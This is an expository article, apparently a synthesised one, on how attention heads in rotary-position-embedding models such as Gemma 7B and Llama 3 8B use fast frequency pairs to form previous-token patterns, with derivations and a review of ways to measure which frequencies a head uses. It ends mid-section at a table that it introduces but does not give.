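# How attention heads use fast and slow rotary frequencies to find the previous token

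## Attention heads, rotary position embedding and the previous-token pattern

Rotary position embedding (RoPE) gives a transformer language model information about the order of its tokens, the words and word fragments that make up a text. It works inside the model's attention heads, which carry information from one token to another, by rotating pairs of numbers by an angle proportional to each token's position. Su, Lu and colleagues (2021) introduced it in *RoFormer*. Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3 both use it, and Chen, Yue and colleagues (2026) describe it as a core component of modern transformers for language, vision and 3D work in *Efficient Matrix Implementation for Rotary Position Embedding*.

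The pairs of numbers in a head rotate at many speeds. The fastest pair turns by one radian, about 57 degrees, from each token to the next. The slowest may turn by less than two degrees over a whole document.

### The attention head

A transformer keeps a vector for every token in the text, made up of 3,072 numbers in Gemma 7B and 4,096 in Llama 3 8B. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream. It starts as the token's embedding, a learned vector that depends only on which token it is. Each layer then reads from the residual stream and adds a result back. Attention layers alternate with multi-layer perceptrons, which process each token's vector separately, so information passes between tokens only through attention.

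An attention layer contains several heads. Elhage and colleagues showed that the usual description of a layer is equivalent to one in which every head works independently and adds its own output to the stream, and this is what makes a single head a sensible thing to study. Gemma 7B has 448 of them (28 layers of 16) and Llama 3 8B has 1,024 (32 layers of 32). Each head goes through the same steps:

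1. Learned matrices turn each token's residual vector into three shorter vectors, a query, a key and a value. Their length is the head size *d*, which is 256 in Gemma 7B and 128 in Llama 3 8B.
2. The head takes the dot product of each query with each key and divides it by √*d*. The result is the logit, the score of that query against that key. (The formulas below leave out the division, which changes nothing in the argument.)
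3. A causal mask sets the logit to minus infinity wherever the key's token comes after the query's, so that no token can draw on its own future.
4. The softmax function exponentiates the remaining logits of each query and divides them by their sum. This gives attention weights, which are positive and add up to one.
5. The head averages the values using those weights, multiplies the average by an output matrix, and adds the product to the residual stream of the query's token.

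A head "attends" to a token when it gives that token a large weight. The offset is the number of tokens from the query back to the key, so it is 0 for the token itself and 1 for the previous token. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, and a sharp pattern in a long text needs a large difference. At the 8,192nd token of a text, if all the other logits are equal, the previous token's logit must exceed them by about 13.6 for the head to give that token 99 percent of the weight.

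Apart from the mask, none of these steps uses position. In the first layer, two copies of the same word have identical keys, so a query gives them the same score wherever they appear. Attention whose logit is the plain dot product of query and key is called NoPE, for "no positional encoding". A model using NoPE can still get some information about order. Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024), in *Round and Round We Go! What Makes Rotary Positional Encodings Useful?*, cite a proof that a transformer could in principle recover absolute positions from the causal mask alone, but they doubt how far it applies in practice, because it relies on a theorem about what sufficiently large networks can approximate.

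Many older models supply position at the input. GPT-2, for example, adds a learned vector for each position to the residual stream, so its previous-token heads work differently. RoPE instead rotates the queries and keys in every layer, between steps 1 and 2, without adding anything to the residual stream.

### How the rotation works

RoPE divides the *d* numbers of a query or key into *d*/2 frequency pairs and treats each pair as a point in a plane. For a token at position *m*, it rotates pair *k* about the origin by the angle *m*θ_k, where

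θ_k = base^(−2(k−1)/d) radians per token, for k = 1, 2, …, d/2.

A pair with coordinates (x, y) thus becomes

(x cos *m*θ_k − y sin *m*θ_k, x sin *m*θ_k + y cos *m*θ_k).

Pair 1 turns at one radian per token whatever the base, and the base sets how quickly the speeds fall from there. In Gemma 7B, which has a base of 10,000 and a head size of 256, each pair is about 7 percent slower than the one before it. In Llama 3 8B, which has a base of 500,000 and a head size of 128, each pair is about 19 percent slower. The symbol θ stands for the speeds in some papers and for the base in others. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, calls the base "rope_theta" in its configuration code for Gemma.

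The rotation uses absolute positions, but the logit depends on them only through the offset. Take a single pair turning at speed θ. Let **a** be the query's two coordinates at position *m*, **b** the key's two coordinates at position *n*, and R(φ) the matrix that rotates a point by the angle φ. Transposing a rotation matrix reverses the rotation, and successive rotations add their angles, so

R(*m*θ)**a** · R(*n*θ)**b** = **a**ᵀ R(−*m*θ) R(*n*θ) **b**
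= **a**ᵀ R(−(*m* − *n*)θ) **b**.

Only the offset *m* − *n* remains. The dot product of two long vectors is the sum of the dot products of their pieces, so the whole logit is a sum over pairs:

logit = Σ_k **a**_kᵀ R(−(*m* − *n*)θ_k) **b**_k.

We can see this geometrically, as EleutherAI's *Rotary Embeddings* explains at more length. Within a pair, the dot product is the length of the query's part times the length of the key's part times the cosine of the angle between them. Moving both tokens 1,000 places rotates both parts by the same additional amount, so the angle between them doesn't change. In the fastest pair, a query at position 10 and a key at position 9 differ by one radian of rotation, as do a query at 1,010 and a key at 1,009.

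At offset 0 the rotations cancel, so a token's logit against itself is the same as it would be with NoPE. But the formula does not remove positional information already in the vectors **a** and **b**, which come from the residual stream and by the middle layers may carry such information from earlier layers.

The formula does not specify which two coordinates form a pair, and implementations differ, so anyone extracting a single pair from a real model needs to know which layout it uses. EleutherAI gives two versions, one that pairs neighbouring coordinates (1 with 2, 3 with 4) and another that pairs each coordinate in the first half of the vector with its counterpart in the second half. In a head of size 128, the fastest pair is coordinates 1 and 2 under the neighbouring layout and coordinates 1 and 65 under the split layout.

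### Speeds and wavelengths in two models

*YaRN* (Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues, 2023), a paper on extending the length of text a model can handle, defines the wavelength of a pair as the number of tokens it needs for one full turn, which is 2π divided by its speed. The table applies this formula to two models that recur in the literature on this subject. *Gemma* (Gemma Team, Google DeepMind, 2024) gives the head size and a training length of 8,192 tokens for Gemma 7B. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives the base and the dimensions for Llama 3 8B, and Meta's model card gives a context of 8k, also 8,192 tokens.

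| Model | Pair | Speed (radians per token) | Wavelength (tokens) | Full turns in 8,192 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 1 (fastest) | 1 | 6.3 | 1,304 |
| Gemma 7B | 65 (middle) | 0.01 | 628 | 13 |
| Gemma 7B | 128 (slowest) | 0.000107 | about 58,500 | 0.14 |
| Llama 3 8B | 1 (fastest) | 1 | 6.3 | 1,304 |
| Llama 3 8B | 33 (middle) | 0.00141 | about 4,440 | 1.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 64 (slowest) | 0.00000246 | about 2,560,000 | 0.003 |

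The models' rotary frequencies match at the top of the range but differ below it. Gemma's slowest pair turns by about 50 degrees over its entire training length, enough to change a dot product noticeably. Llama's slowest pair turns by only about one degree, so for most purposes it is a NoPE channel. Llama 3 8B also has fewer fast pairs, with four of its 64 turning at more than half a radian per token, compared with ten of Gemma's 128.

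In both models, many pairs never complete a turn during training (28 of 128 in Gemma 7B and 29 of 64 in Llama 3 8B). Peng and colleagues suggest that a network could get absolute position from these pairs. This is consistent with the derivation above, because a token's absolute position is its offset from the first token of the text, and a pair that never completes a turn gives each such offset its own angle. Pairs with short wavelengths repeat their angles many times and, according to Peng and colleagues, carry only relative position.

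The lower rows for Llama do not apply to Llama 3.1, which handles up to 131,072 tokens. Llama 3.1 slows the pairs with long wavelengths by up to a factor of eight but leaves those with wavelengths below about 2,000 tokens unchanged, so the fastest pairs are the same in both versions. In one place, Barbero and colleagues give the slowest speed as roughly 1/base "rotations" per token, but the unit should be radians, a difference of a factor of 6.3.

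### Previous-token heads

In a grid of a head's attention weights, with a row for each query and a column for each key, each offset is a diagonal line. A diagonal head puts most of its weight on the main diagonal (offset 0), while a previous-token head puts most of it on the line just below (offset 1). For their proofs, Barbero and colleagues define the previous-token pattern strictly: a head can learn it if, for texts up to any fixed length, the head can bring the weight on offset 1 as close to one as desired. Trained heads are often less exact. Elhage and colleagues found a previous-token head in the first layer of a small two-layer model that attended mainly to the previous token, and to a lesser extent to the current token and the one two back. In *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) treat previous-token heads as one type of slash-dominant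 head, a broader class whose average attention concentrates on some fixed offset.

Previous-token heads matter mainly because they form half of the induction circuit, a two-step mechanism for repeating text. Suppose a document mentions "Marta Lindqvist" and, a page later, "Marta" again, with each name being one token. At the first "Lindqvist", a previous-token head has copied the identity of the preceding token, "Marta", into the residual stream. At the second "Marta", a head in a later layer, called the induction head, has a query that matches keys carrying the information "preceded by Marta". It therefore attends to "Lindqvist" and raises the probability of that token coming next. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) point out that this works for any pair of tokens, even random ones, because it does not rely on stored statistics about which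 words follow which. Elhage and colleagues note that models that keep position vectors in the residual stream have a second way to build an induction head. That method is not available with rotary attention, which makes the previous-token head more important in models like Llama.

It is less clear how much of a large model's ability depends on this circuit. Olsson and colleagues had causal evidence from small models but mostly correlational evidence from large ones. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that silencing the induction heads in models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters reduced their accuracy at predicting synthetic token sequences to chance, while silencing the same number of randomly chosen other heads had little effect. A 3-billion-parameter model got much worse but stayed above chance. In *The Dual-Route Model of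 Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found a parallel set of heads that copy whole words by meaning. They concluded that token-by-token induction heads are vital for verbatim copying but perhaps less so for learning from context in general. Both experiments removed induction heads, not the previous-token heads that feed them, so they are only indirect evidence that previous-token heads are important.

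A previous-token head in a RoPE model has to distinguish offset 1 from offsets 0 and 2, and it has 64 or 128 rotary frequencies with which to do so. Barbero and colleagues reported that Gemma 7B uses the fastest ones. Which frequencies do previous-token heads use across models, and does knowing this help locate these heads among the thousand or so in a model like Llama 3 8B?

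## How rotation lets a head pick out the previous token

A head can attend to the previous token if every token has the same query and every token has the same key, with the key equal to the query rotated by exactly one token position. Barbero and colleagues proved this by constructing such a head. Their construction also shows why the head needs several fast pairs.

### The construction

Choose any non-zero vector ψ of length *d*, and let ψ_k be its two coordinates in frequency pair *k*. Every token's query is ψ. Every token's key is ψ with each pair turned forward by the angle that pair covers in one token, so the key's part in pair *k* is R(θ_k)ψ_k. Putting these into the formula for the logit at offset *r* gives

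logit(r) = Σ_k ψ_kᵀ R(−rθ_k) R(θ_k) ψ_k
= Σ_k ψ_kᵀ R(−(r − 1)θ_k) ψ_k
= Σ_k |ψ_k|² cos((r − 1)θ_k).

The last line uses the fact that a dot product equals the product of the two vectors' lengths and the cosine of the angle between them. At offset 1 every cosine equals 1, so the logit equals the squared length of ψ. RoPE rotates the key at position *n* by *n*θ, and the extra rotation built into the key brings the total to (*n* + 1)θ. RoPE rotates the query at position *n* + 1 by the same angle, so each key lines up with the query of the next token.

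No other offset can tie with this one. A tie would need (*r* − 1)θ_k to be a whole number of turns in every pair that ψ uses. Each θ_k is a fractional power of a whole number, so it and its integer multiples are algebraic (roots of polynomials with integer coefficients). A nonzero whole number of turns is an integer multiple of π, which is not algebraic, so (*r* − 1)θ_k can be a whole number of turns only when it is zero, at *r* = 1.

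After softmax, the weight on the previous token is

1 / (1 + Σ_{r≠1} exp(−Σ_k |ψ_k|² (1 − cos((r − 1)θ_k)))).

Making ψ longer without changing its direction drives every exponential towards zero. For any fixed length of text, the weight on offset 1 then gets as close to one as desired, as the strict definition requires. The first token is an exception because it has no predecessor and can only attend to itself. This result is the previous-token half of Barbero and colleagues' Theorem 5.3.

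A diagonal head, which attends to the current token, leaves out the extra turn. With queries and keys both equal to ψ, the logit is Σ_k |ψ_k|² cos(*r*θ_k), which peaks at offset 0. This pattern is easier to produce than a previous-token one because the causal mask removes the key on one side of the peak. A previous-token head peaks at offset 1 and has neighbours on both sides, at offsets 0 and 2, which get the same score because the cosine is symmetric.

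The formula doesn't depend on what the tokens are, so the head would behave identically on any text. But its query and key matrices must each map very different residual vectors to a single vector. A linear map can do this only if the residual vectors share a component or the model adds a constant bias. Trained heads come fairly close to this construction. Cheng and colleagues measured nearly constant queries or keys in the slash-dominant heads of three models, and Barbero and colleagues found that positional heads in Gemma 7B resemble the construction.

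### Other offsets, and the belief in decay

Rotating the key by *s* tokens' worth instead of one moves the peak to offset *s*. Barbero and colleagues state in Proposition 3.1 that, for any non-zero query and any distance, there is a key that receives the largest weight at exactly that distance when every token has that key. In exact arithmetic, a head can therefore peak 500 tokens back just as it can peak one token back.

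This is awkward for a popular explanation of why RoPE works, namely that it makes attention fade with distance. The idea goes back to Su and colleagues, who listed "long-term decay" among the properties of RoPE and said that the inner product of query and key decays as their distance grows. What they derived is a ceiling on its size:

|logit(r)| ≤ (max_k |h_{k+1} − h_k|) × Σ_j |S_j(r)|.

Here h_k is a complex number that combines the query's and the key's parts in pair *k*, with h set to zero after the last pair, and S_j(r) is the sum of the first *j* rotations, e^{irθ_1} + … + e^{irθ_j}. Su and colleagues plotted the average size of these sums and showed that it falls with distance. But the logit need not fall when its bound does. The first factor in the bound depends on the query and key, and in a head built to peak at offset 500 it is large enough to allow the peak. The bound also limits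 only the logit's absolute value, so a strongly negative logit that shrinks towards zero is rising, and the head attends more to that key.

Proposition 3.2 gives a case where the logit does not decay with distance. If the coordinates of the query and key are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, the expected logit is zero at every distance. The proof uses the fact that rotating such a vector does not change its distribution. The same argument also shows that the logit's entire distribution is the same at every distance, which is stronger than what the proposition claims. In simulations by Barbero and colleagues, logits decayed when all the queries and keys were vectors of ones, which are perfectly aligned before rotation, but not when they were random. There was also no clear decay when one random query and one random key were repeated along the whole sequence.

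The two propositions cannot settle how trained heads behave, because real queries and keys are neither vectors of ones nor independent random draws. They do show that RoPE doesn't impose decay on every head. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) supports a narrower claim, that a head relying only on slowly rotating dimensions shows decay with distance, though much weaker decay than an explicit distance penalty would produce. This fits the formula, because the score from an aligned query and key in a single slow pair follows the first part of a cosine, which falls steadily for half a turn. *Beyond Sequential Distance* (2026), a paper on position encoding for models that handle several kinds of input, still presents long-term decay as a general consequence of RoPE's choice of rotation speeds.

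### Why the pairs must be fast

Theorem 5.3 holds for any set of speeds, including very slow ones, because it lets ψ grow without limit. A trained model's vectors have ordinary lengths, so speed matters a great deal.

The strength of pair *k*, A_k, is its contribution to the logit at the peak. It equals |ψ_k|²/√*d*, where the division by √*d* is included because the actual size of the logit now matters. Moving one token off the peak reduces the pair's contribution by A_k(1 − cos θ_k). This reduction is 0.46 of the strength at 1 radian per token, but only about 2 × 10⁻⁸ of it at 0.0002 radians per token, a speed near the bottom of Gemma's range. To put the previous token's logit one unit above its neighbours', the fast pair needs a strength of about 2.2 and the slow pair a strength of about 50 million.

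The drop in score is so small partly because a cosine is flat at its peak. For a small angle θ, the drop is about θ²/2, so halving the speed divides it by four. A slow pair separates adjacent tokens somewhat better a quarter of a turn from its peak, where the cosine is steepest, but even there its score changes by no more than θ per token, or 0.0002 of its strength. Wu, Du and Peng (2026), in *RoPE at the End of Its Rope?*, call this failure "positional insensitivity" and define it as a change between adjacent positions that is too small relative to the overall strength of the query and key.

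By the same sum, the rest of the range could help only a little in a model like Llama 3 8B. If its ten fastest pairs all had a strength of 1, the score would drop by 1.39 one token away from the peak, and the fastest four would account for 1.13 of that. Adding the other 54 pairs at the same strength would increase the drop by only 0.025. Gemma 7B's speeds are closer together, so its ten fastest pairs would produce a drop of 2.69.

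### Why one fast pair is not enough

The fastest pair separates neighbours best, but it completes a turn about every 6.3 tokens, so its scores nearly repeat at offsets close to a whole number of turns. A key 44 tokens beyond the peak has gone through almost exactly seven turns, and its score is only 0.00016 of the pair's strength below the maximum. At 710 tokens beyond the peak, the shortfall is less than 2 × 10⁻⁹ of the pair's strength, because 710 radians is almost exactly 113 turns. Keys at multiples of 710 score nearly as high, so at the end of an 8,192-token text, a head with only this pair could barely distinguish eleven earlier tokens from the previous one.

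Engineers call it aliasing when different offsets produce practically the same signal. Choosing another speed would change which offsets coincide, but some still would. Barbero and colleagues cite a standard result (their Lemma A.2) that if a speed is an irrational fraction of a turn, its multiples come arbitrarily close to any angle, including zero. The longer the text, the more closely some other token's rotation can match the previous token's.

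In *Disentangling the Expressivity of RoPE*, Jerad, Svete and colleagues (2026) use this to derive a limit on text length for a head with a single speed. Their criterion is strict. The head's lead over its nearest rival must be large enough that the rival's share of the softmax rounds to exactly zero in the computer's arithmetic. At a speed of 1 radian per token, the closest rival among the first 709 tokens beyond the peak is at 333, and it trails by 3.9 × 10⁻⁵ of the strength. Including the 710th token cuts the lead to 1.8 × 10⁻⁹ of the strength, so a head that just met the criterion before would have to become about 21,000 times stronger to keep meeting it.

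Jerad and colleagues also trained small transformers to decide whether a string ends in a particular letter, a task that a head can solve by looking back one step from the end marker. The training strings had up to 40 symbols and the test strings up to 500. On average, ordinary RoPE generalised to longer strings than NoPE did at six of the seven bases they tried, all except 10,000, the base Gemma 7B uses. They suggest that the behaviour becomes brittle in longer strings because offsets collide numerically. That fits their theorem, but the scores alone cannot show that the trained heads used this mechanism.

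A head can resolve this ambiguity by combining pairs that rotate at different speeds. In a pair that rotates 1 radian per token, the key 710 tokens beyond the peak looks like the previous token. Gemma's second pair rotates 0.93 radians per token, so at that key it is 56 degrees from a whole number of turns and loses 44 percent of its strength. A distant key can match the previous token's score only if it is close to a whole number of turns from the peak in every pair. *Rotary Positional Embeddings as Phase Modulation* (2026) compares this use of slower pairs to resolve the ambiguity of faster ones to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which recovers a whole number from its remainders after division by several others. A clock is perhaps a more familiar comparison, since its hour hand shows which turn the minute hand is on, although the example below doesn't need a pair nearly that slow.

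### An example with ten pairs

Gemma's ten fastest pairs rotate by 0.52 to 1 radian per token. The table compares a head that uses these ten pairs at a strength of 1 each with one that uses only the fastest pair at a strength of 10 and one that uses the ten slowest pairs at a strength of 1 each. All three heads have the same logit at offset 1, and each entry shows how far the logit at another offset falls below it.

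| Offset | Fastest pair alone | Ten fastest pairs | Ten slowest pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 2 | 4.60 | 2.69 | 0.00000012 |
| 3 | 14.2 | 9.10 | 0.00000048 |
| 9 | 11.5 | 6.37 | 0.0000077 |
| 45 | 0.0016 | 9.38 | 0.00023 |
| 711 | 0.00000002 | 7.60 | 0.06 |

The single fast pair rejects neighbours best but fails to reject offset 711. Spreading the same strength over ten pairs reduces the previous token's lead over its neighbours but suppresses the distant copies. The ten slow pairs barely distinguish any of these offsets.

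These leads must be large enough when the head attends over thousands of keys at once. If *N* other keys all score the same amount below the peak, the peak keeps half the weight when that amount is ln *N*, because the other keys' exponentials then add up to the peak's own. With 4,000 other keys, keeping half the weight requires a lead of 8.3.

In the ten-pair head, some distances compete with the previous token more strongly than others. Wu and colleagues proved that, over a long enough range of distances, a sum of fast cosines has a mean close to zero and a variance close to half the sum of the squared strengths. They treat this sum as approximately Gaussian noise. With ten pairs of strength 1, the standard deviation is √5, or about 2.2, so the peak of 10 is about 4.5 standard deviations above the mean. Using more pairs makes the peak stand out more, because its height grows in proportion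 to the number of pairs while the standard deviation grows only with the square root of that number. For *K* equal pairs, the peak is √(2*K*) standard deviations above the mean.

For the previous token to get half the weight among 4,000 keys, each of the ten pairs needs a strength of about 1.15. This estimate assumes that the angles at distant offsets behave like random ones, so the rivals' total can be estimated from the average of exp(A cos φ) over a full turn. If every rival had the average score, a lead of 8.3 would be enough, which takes a strength of only 0.83 per pair, but some rivals score above average and raise the requirement. At a strength of 2, the previous token gets about 96 percent of the weight. Multiplying the strengths of 1.15 and 2 by Gemma's √256 = 16 and taking square roots gives lengths of 4.3 and 5.7 for the query's and key's parts in each pair. These lengths are realistic,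 since Barbero and colleagues report that the parts stay below about 10 in one of Gemma's diagonal heads.

The example also shows why the keys need to be nearly constant. Offsets 0 and 2 still score 73 percent of the peak. If the previous token's key were 27 percent shorter than the current token's, the two tokens would tie, and making the query longer would not break the tie. A clean pattern therefore requires keys that vary little between tokens or a larger contribution from the fastest pairs.

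### Whether gradient descent can find it

That a suitable ψ exists does not mean training will reach it. Cheng and colleagues proved that it does in a simplified setting, starting from a condition on the speeds. The condition, their Assumption 5.1, splits the pairs into two groups. In the first group, the plain sum of cosines must look like a pulse:

| Σ_k cos(θ_k x) − C₁δ(x) − C₂ | ≤ ε for every whole number x from −N to N,

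where *N* is the length of the prompt, δ(x) is 1 at x = 0 and 0 elsewhere, and ε is at most a constant times C₁/*N*. The sum is thus a spike of height C₁ on an almost flat floor at height C₂. The remaining pairs, which carry the content of the tokens, must turn so slowly that their total rotation over the prompt is negligible.

To check the condition on real models, Cheng and colleagues selected the pairs that contribute most to the logits of slash-dominant heads in Gemma 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, and plotted the equally weighted sum of those pairs' cosines. All three curves had a tall central spike, and they concluded that the models satisfy the condition. The plots support the general shape better than they support the tolerance. The assumption requires an error that shrinks as 1/*N*, but by Wu and colleagues' result, the floor under a sum of *K* fast cosines keeps fluctuating with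 a standard deviation of about √(*K*/2), however long the text becomes. The ten-pair example is even further from meeting the assumption, because the neighbours of its peak reach 73 percent of the peak's height, too high to count as part of a flat floor.

The theorem concerns a transformer with two attention layers of one head each. The transformer receives a list of inputs and outputs, x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂ and so on, generated by a hidden linear rule, and must predict the output for a final input that has appeared before. This is the induction circuit applied to a regression problem. The first layer links each y to the x just before it, and the second finds the y whose x matches the final input.

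Cheng and colleagues proved that gradient descent learns the two steps in that order. In the first stage, the first-layer head comes to put at least 1 − ε₁ of its weight on the previous token, where ε₁ shrinks like 1/√*N*. The number of steps needed is at most polynomial in the size of the problem, and a taller pulse lowers the bound. In the second stage the other head learns to match inputs, and the prediction error becomes small. If the data placed each x some other distance before its y, the same argument would produce a head at that offset. (Confusingly, this theorem is also numbered 5.3.)

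The proof fixes most of the solution in advance. Every token's embedding contains the same vector, stored in coordinates separate from the token's content, and the first layer's query and key matrices can act only on that shared vector. The key matrix is frozen at a value that gives every pair in the pulse group equal strength, and the value and output matrices are frozen as well. The possible inputs are perpendicular to one another and equally common, there are no multi-layer perceptrons, and the two query matrices train one after the other. The proof therefore assumes near-constant queries and keys, and in the first layer gradient descent has to learn essentially only the angle between them. Cheng and colleagues note that with a large enough learning rate each stage takes essentially one step, and that training in deep models may be far less predictable.

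The theorem shows that the ingredients are enough, at least in this small model. Cheng and colleagues call their conditions "sufficient" in the abstract of their ICML paper, which leaves open whether a head could reach the same pattern without them.

### What a head without rotation cannot do

Barbero and colleagues' Proposition 5.2 says that a NoPE head cannot learn either the diagonal or the previous-token pattern, and the proof needs only three tokens. Take the sequence BOS, x, x, where BOS is the marker at the start of a text and x is any token. Without rotation, both copies of x get the same logit from the third token's query. Write *a* for that logit and *b* for the logit of BOS. Each copy receives the weight

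1 / (2 + exp(b − a)),

which is always below one half, however long the query and key become. Both patterns need a weight that can approach one. RoPE breaks the tie by turning the two identical keys to different angles.

The argument depends on the two copies of x entering the head with identical residual vectors. This holds in the first layer of a NoPE model but can fail in any later layer. Suppose a first-layer head spreads its attention evenly over all positions the causal mask allows. The second token then gives BOS a weight of one half, and the third gives it one third. If the head writes a recognisable value from BOS into the residual stream, the two copies of x now contain different amounts of it, and a head in the next layer can use that difference to distinguish them.

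Barbero and colleagues acknowledge this limit, saying that their result concerns a head "operating in isolation" and making no claim about what several heads in sequence can do. The limit does not matter for first-layer heads, and Gemma 7B has previous-token and diagonal heads in its first layer. In a deeper layer, a previous-token pattern alone does not prove that the head gets its positional information from its own rotation.

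## What it means for a head to use a frequency

Every frequency pair in a trained head holds some part of its queries and keys, so a claim that a head "uses the fast pairs" needs a measurement to support it. Researchers have measured this with the lengths of the queries and keys, the squared size of each pair's wave, statistics of the weight matrices, and experiments that change the rotation. These measures can lead to opposite conclusions about the same head.

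All of them concern the contribution that one pair makes to one logit. Let **q** and **k** be the query's and key's parts in a pair turning at speed θ. At offset *r* the pair contributes

c(r) = |**q**| |**k**| cos(rθ − φ),

where the phase φ is the angle from the query's part to the key's part before rotation. The cosine peaks where *r*θ equals φ, so in the previous-token construction φ equals θ in every pair. When the lengths and phases barely change from token to token, as Cheng and colleagues found in slash-dominant heads, the sum over pairs depends only on the offset. This sum is the head's positional kernel. In most heads the lengths and phases do change with the tokens, and the logit then mixes position with content.

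### Norm and energy

A cosine lies between −1 and 1, so a pair's contribution is at most |**q**||**k**| in magnitude. This is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, and Barbero and colleagues rely on it when they plot the average length, or norm, of the query's part and the key's part in each pair. Norms can rule pairs out, because a pair whose parts are always short cannot contribute much at any offset. A large norm means only that the pair could matter. Rotation leaves lengths unchanged, so norms give no information about the phase, which is needed to tell whether a pair favours offset 0, 1 or 500.

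The norm of the queries or of the keys alone can also mislead. Doubling every query's part in a pair and halving every key's part would change the plots of both norms but none of the logits, which depend on the norms only through their product. *Towards Economical Inference* (Ji, Guo and colleagues, 2025) ranks each head's pairs by that product. The product is also a better measure in Llama 3 8B because groups of four heads share one set of keys, so all four have the same key norms even if only one is a previous-token head.

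Wu, Liu and Jadbabaie (2026), in *How Data Shapes RoPE Frequency Usage*, wanted a measure of each pair's effect on the score itself. They write the contribution as

c(r) = a cos(rθ) + b sin(rθ), with a = q₁k₁ + q₂k₂ and b = q₁k₂ − q₂k₁,

and define the pair's energy as the average of a² + b² over texts and token pairs. Dividing each pair's energy by the total gives a spectrum. But multiplying out the squares shows that a² + b² = |**q**|²|**k**|², so energy is the mean square of the norm bound. It always uses the product, which is an advantage over separate plots of queries and keys, but it discards the phase just as norm does.

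For a fast pair with a fixed amplitude, energy is a fairly good measure of how much the pair makes the score vary with position, because the square of its contribution, averaged over many turns, is half the energy. But a pair that hardly turns can have the same energy and contribute almost the same amount at every position.

### A large contribution that decides nothing

Suppose a head's queries and keys are nonzero in only two pairs of dimensions. One pair rotates at the slowest frequency in Llama 3 8B and adds about 100 to every key's logit, since rotation lowers its contribution by only 0.02 at the far end of an 8,192-token text. The other rotates at 1 radian per token and adds 10 cos(*r* − 1), where *r* is the number of tokens back to the key. This term ranges from −10 to 10 and peaks at the previous token.

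Because softmax depends only on the differences between logits, the head attends exactly as it would without the slow pair. At the sixth token of a text, it gives the previous token 98 percent of the weight.

The slow pair ranks above the fast pair by both norm and energy. Its norm bound is ten times as large, and it has 99 percent of the energy. Wu, Liu and Jadbabaie also summarise each head by an effective frequency, which is an energy-weighted average of its pairs' speeds on a logarithmic scale. For this head it would be 0.0000028 radians per token, a wavelength of more than two million tokens, although the whole pattern comes from the fast pair, which has a wavelength of 6.3 tokens.

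Now suppose the slow pair's contribution varies with the key: it is still 100 for most tokens but 120 for full stops, whose keys are 20 percent longer in that pair. A full stop three tokens back then has a logit of 115.8, against 110 for an ordinary previous token, and gets 99.7 percent of the attention weight. The slow pair now determines where the head attends. Yet if one key in ten is a full stop, the slow pair's share of the energy rises only from 99.01 to 99.05 percent, so a head that attends purely by position and a head that attends to full stops would have practically the same spectrum.

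To score higher than the previous token, a key at offset 3 needs an extra 14.2 from the slow pair, but a key at offset 7 needs only 0.4, because the fast pair has almost completed a full turn since its peak. A pair's influence on where a query attends depends on how much its contribution differs between the competing keys, relative to the differences that other pairs produce. Its average contribution across those keys has no effect, so subtracting that average for each query before measuring the pair's size would remove the problem in this example.

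A slow pair's contribution is also roughly constant only over short texts. At 0.0002 radians per token, an aligned pair that contributes 100 at offset 0 contributes 7.9 less at offset 2,000, so in a long text it can strongly favour recent tokens.

A real head can combine both cases. Barbero and colleagues describe one in Gemma 7B that attends to the previous token if it is an apostrophe and otherwise to the BOS token. Before rotation, and after division by √256, one slow pair contributes about −5.3 to the logit of every ordinary key and +1.6 to that of BOS. This raises BOS by about 6.9 relative to every ordinary key, without changing how the ordinary keys rank against each other.

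*FASA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for speeding up attention over long texts. For each query, it compares the *K* keys that score highest on one pair alone with the *K* that score highest on the whole head. The fraction of keys that the two sets share is the pair's "contextual agreement". Adding a constant to every key does not change this measure. The best eight of each head's 64 pairs together recovered 43 percent of the head's top 64 keys.

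In the two-pair example, the fast pair would agree perfectly with the head as long as the slow pair's contribution stayed constant. But the measure considers only the order of the keys, so a pair that ranks them correctly agrees perfectly even if its scores differ by only a millionth of a unit. The choice of *K* also matters. Wang and colleagues' maps of individual pairs use 256 keys, which makes sense for heads that gather information widely, but a previous-token head would give almost no attention to 255 of them.

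### The sine component

Energy adds the squares of *a* and *b*, but only *b* distinguishes keys behind the query from keys ahead of it. A cosine is the same for an angle and its negative, so the term a cos(*r*θ) gives a key the same score *r* places behind the query as *r* places ahead. The term b sin(*r*θ) changes sign between the two positions. *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* (Li, 2026) treats this sine component as the directional part of a pair.

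The causal mask already prevents a head from attending to later tokens, but sensitivity to direction still helps it prefer the previous token (offset 1) to the current one (offset 0). In the previous-token construction, a pair of strength *A* has a = *A* cos θ and b = *A* sin θ. The sine component therefore has 71 percent of the pair's energy when θ is 1 radian per token and almost none when θ is 0.0002.

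Li computes the split from the weights, without running any text through the model. The query's part and the key's part are each linear functions of their own token's residual vector, so one matrix gives *a* for any two residual vectors and another gives *b*. Li derives two statistics for each head from the sizes of these matrices. The first is the share of the rotary interaction that lies in the sine components, which is about one half before training. The second is a frequency centroid, which summarizes the speeds of those components.

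Interpreting the share requires knowing how fast each pair turns. Between offsets 0 and 1, a sine coefficient of 100 changes the score by 84 in a pair turning at 1 radian per token, but by only 0.02 in a pair turning at 0.0002 radians per token.

This measure can miss a head's use of fast frequencies. In a diagonal head with identical queries and keys, the sine component *b* is zero in every pair, even if the head relies entirely on the fastest pairs. A head with no sine component can also still be a previous-token head, because a symmetric kernel can have equal peaks at offsets 1 and −1, and the causal mask removes the one at −1.

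Using weights alone also has drawbacks. The size of a matrix reflects every direction a residual vector could take, including directions that never occur in practice. Matrix size also leaves out any constant bias the model adds to queries and keys, which is one way a head can make them nearly constant. As a check, Li applied the same calculation to three models without rotary embedding, using made-up pairs, and found no significant relation to previous-token attention.

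### Changing the rotation

These statistics don't establish whether a head's pattern depends on a particular pair, so researchers test this by changing the pair and checking whether the pattern remains. They can delete the pair's sine component, leave the pair unrotated or remove it altogether. The table shows the effect of each change on the head from the previous section that uses Gemma's ten fastest pairs at a strength of 1 each.

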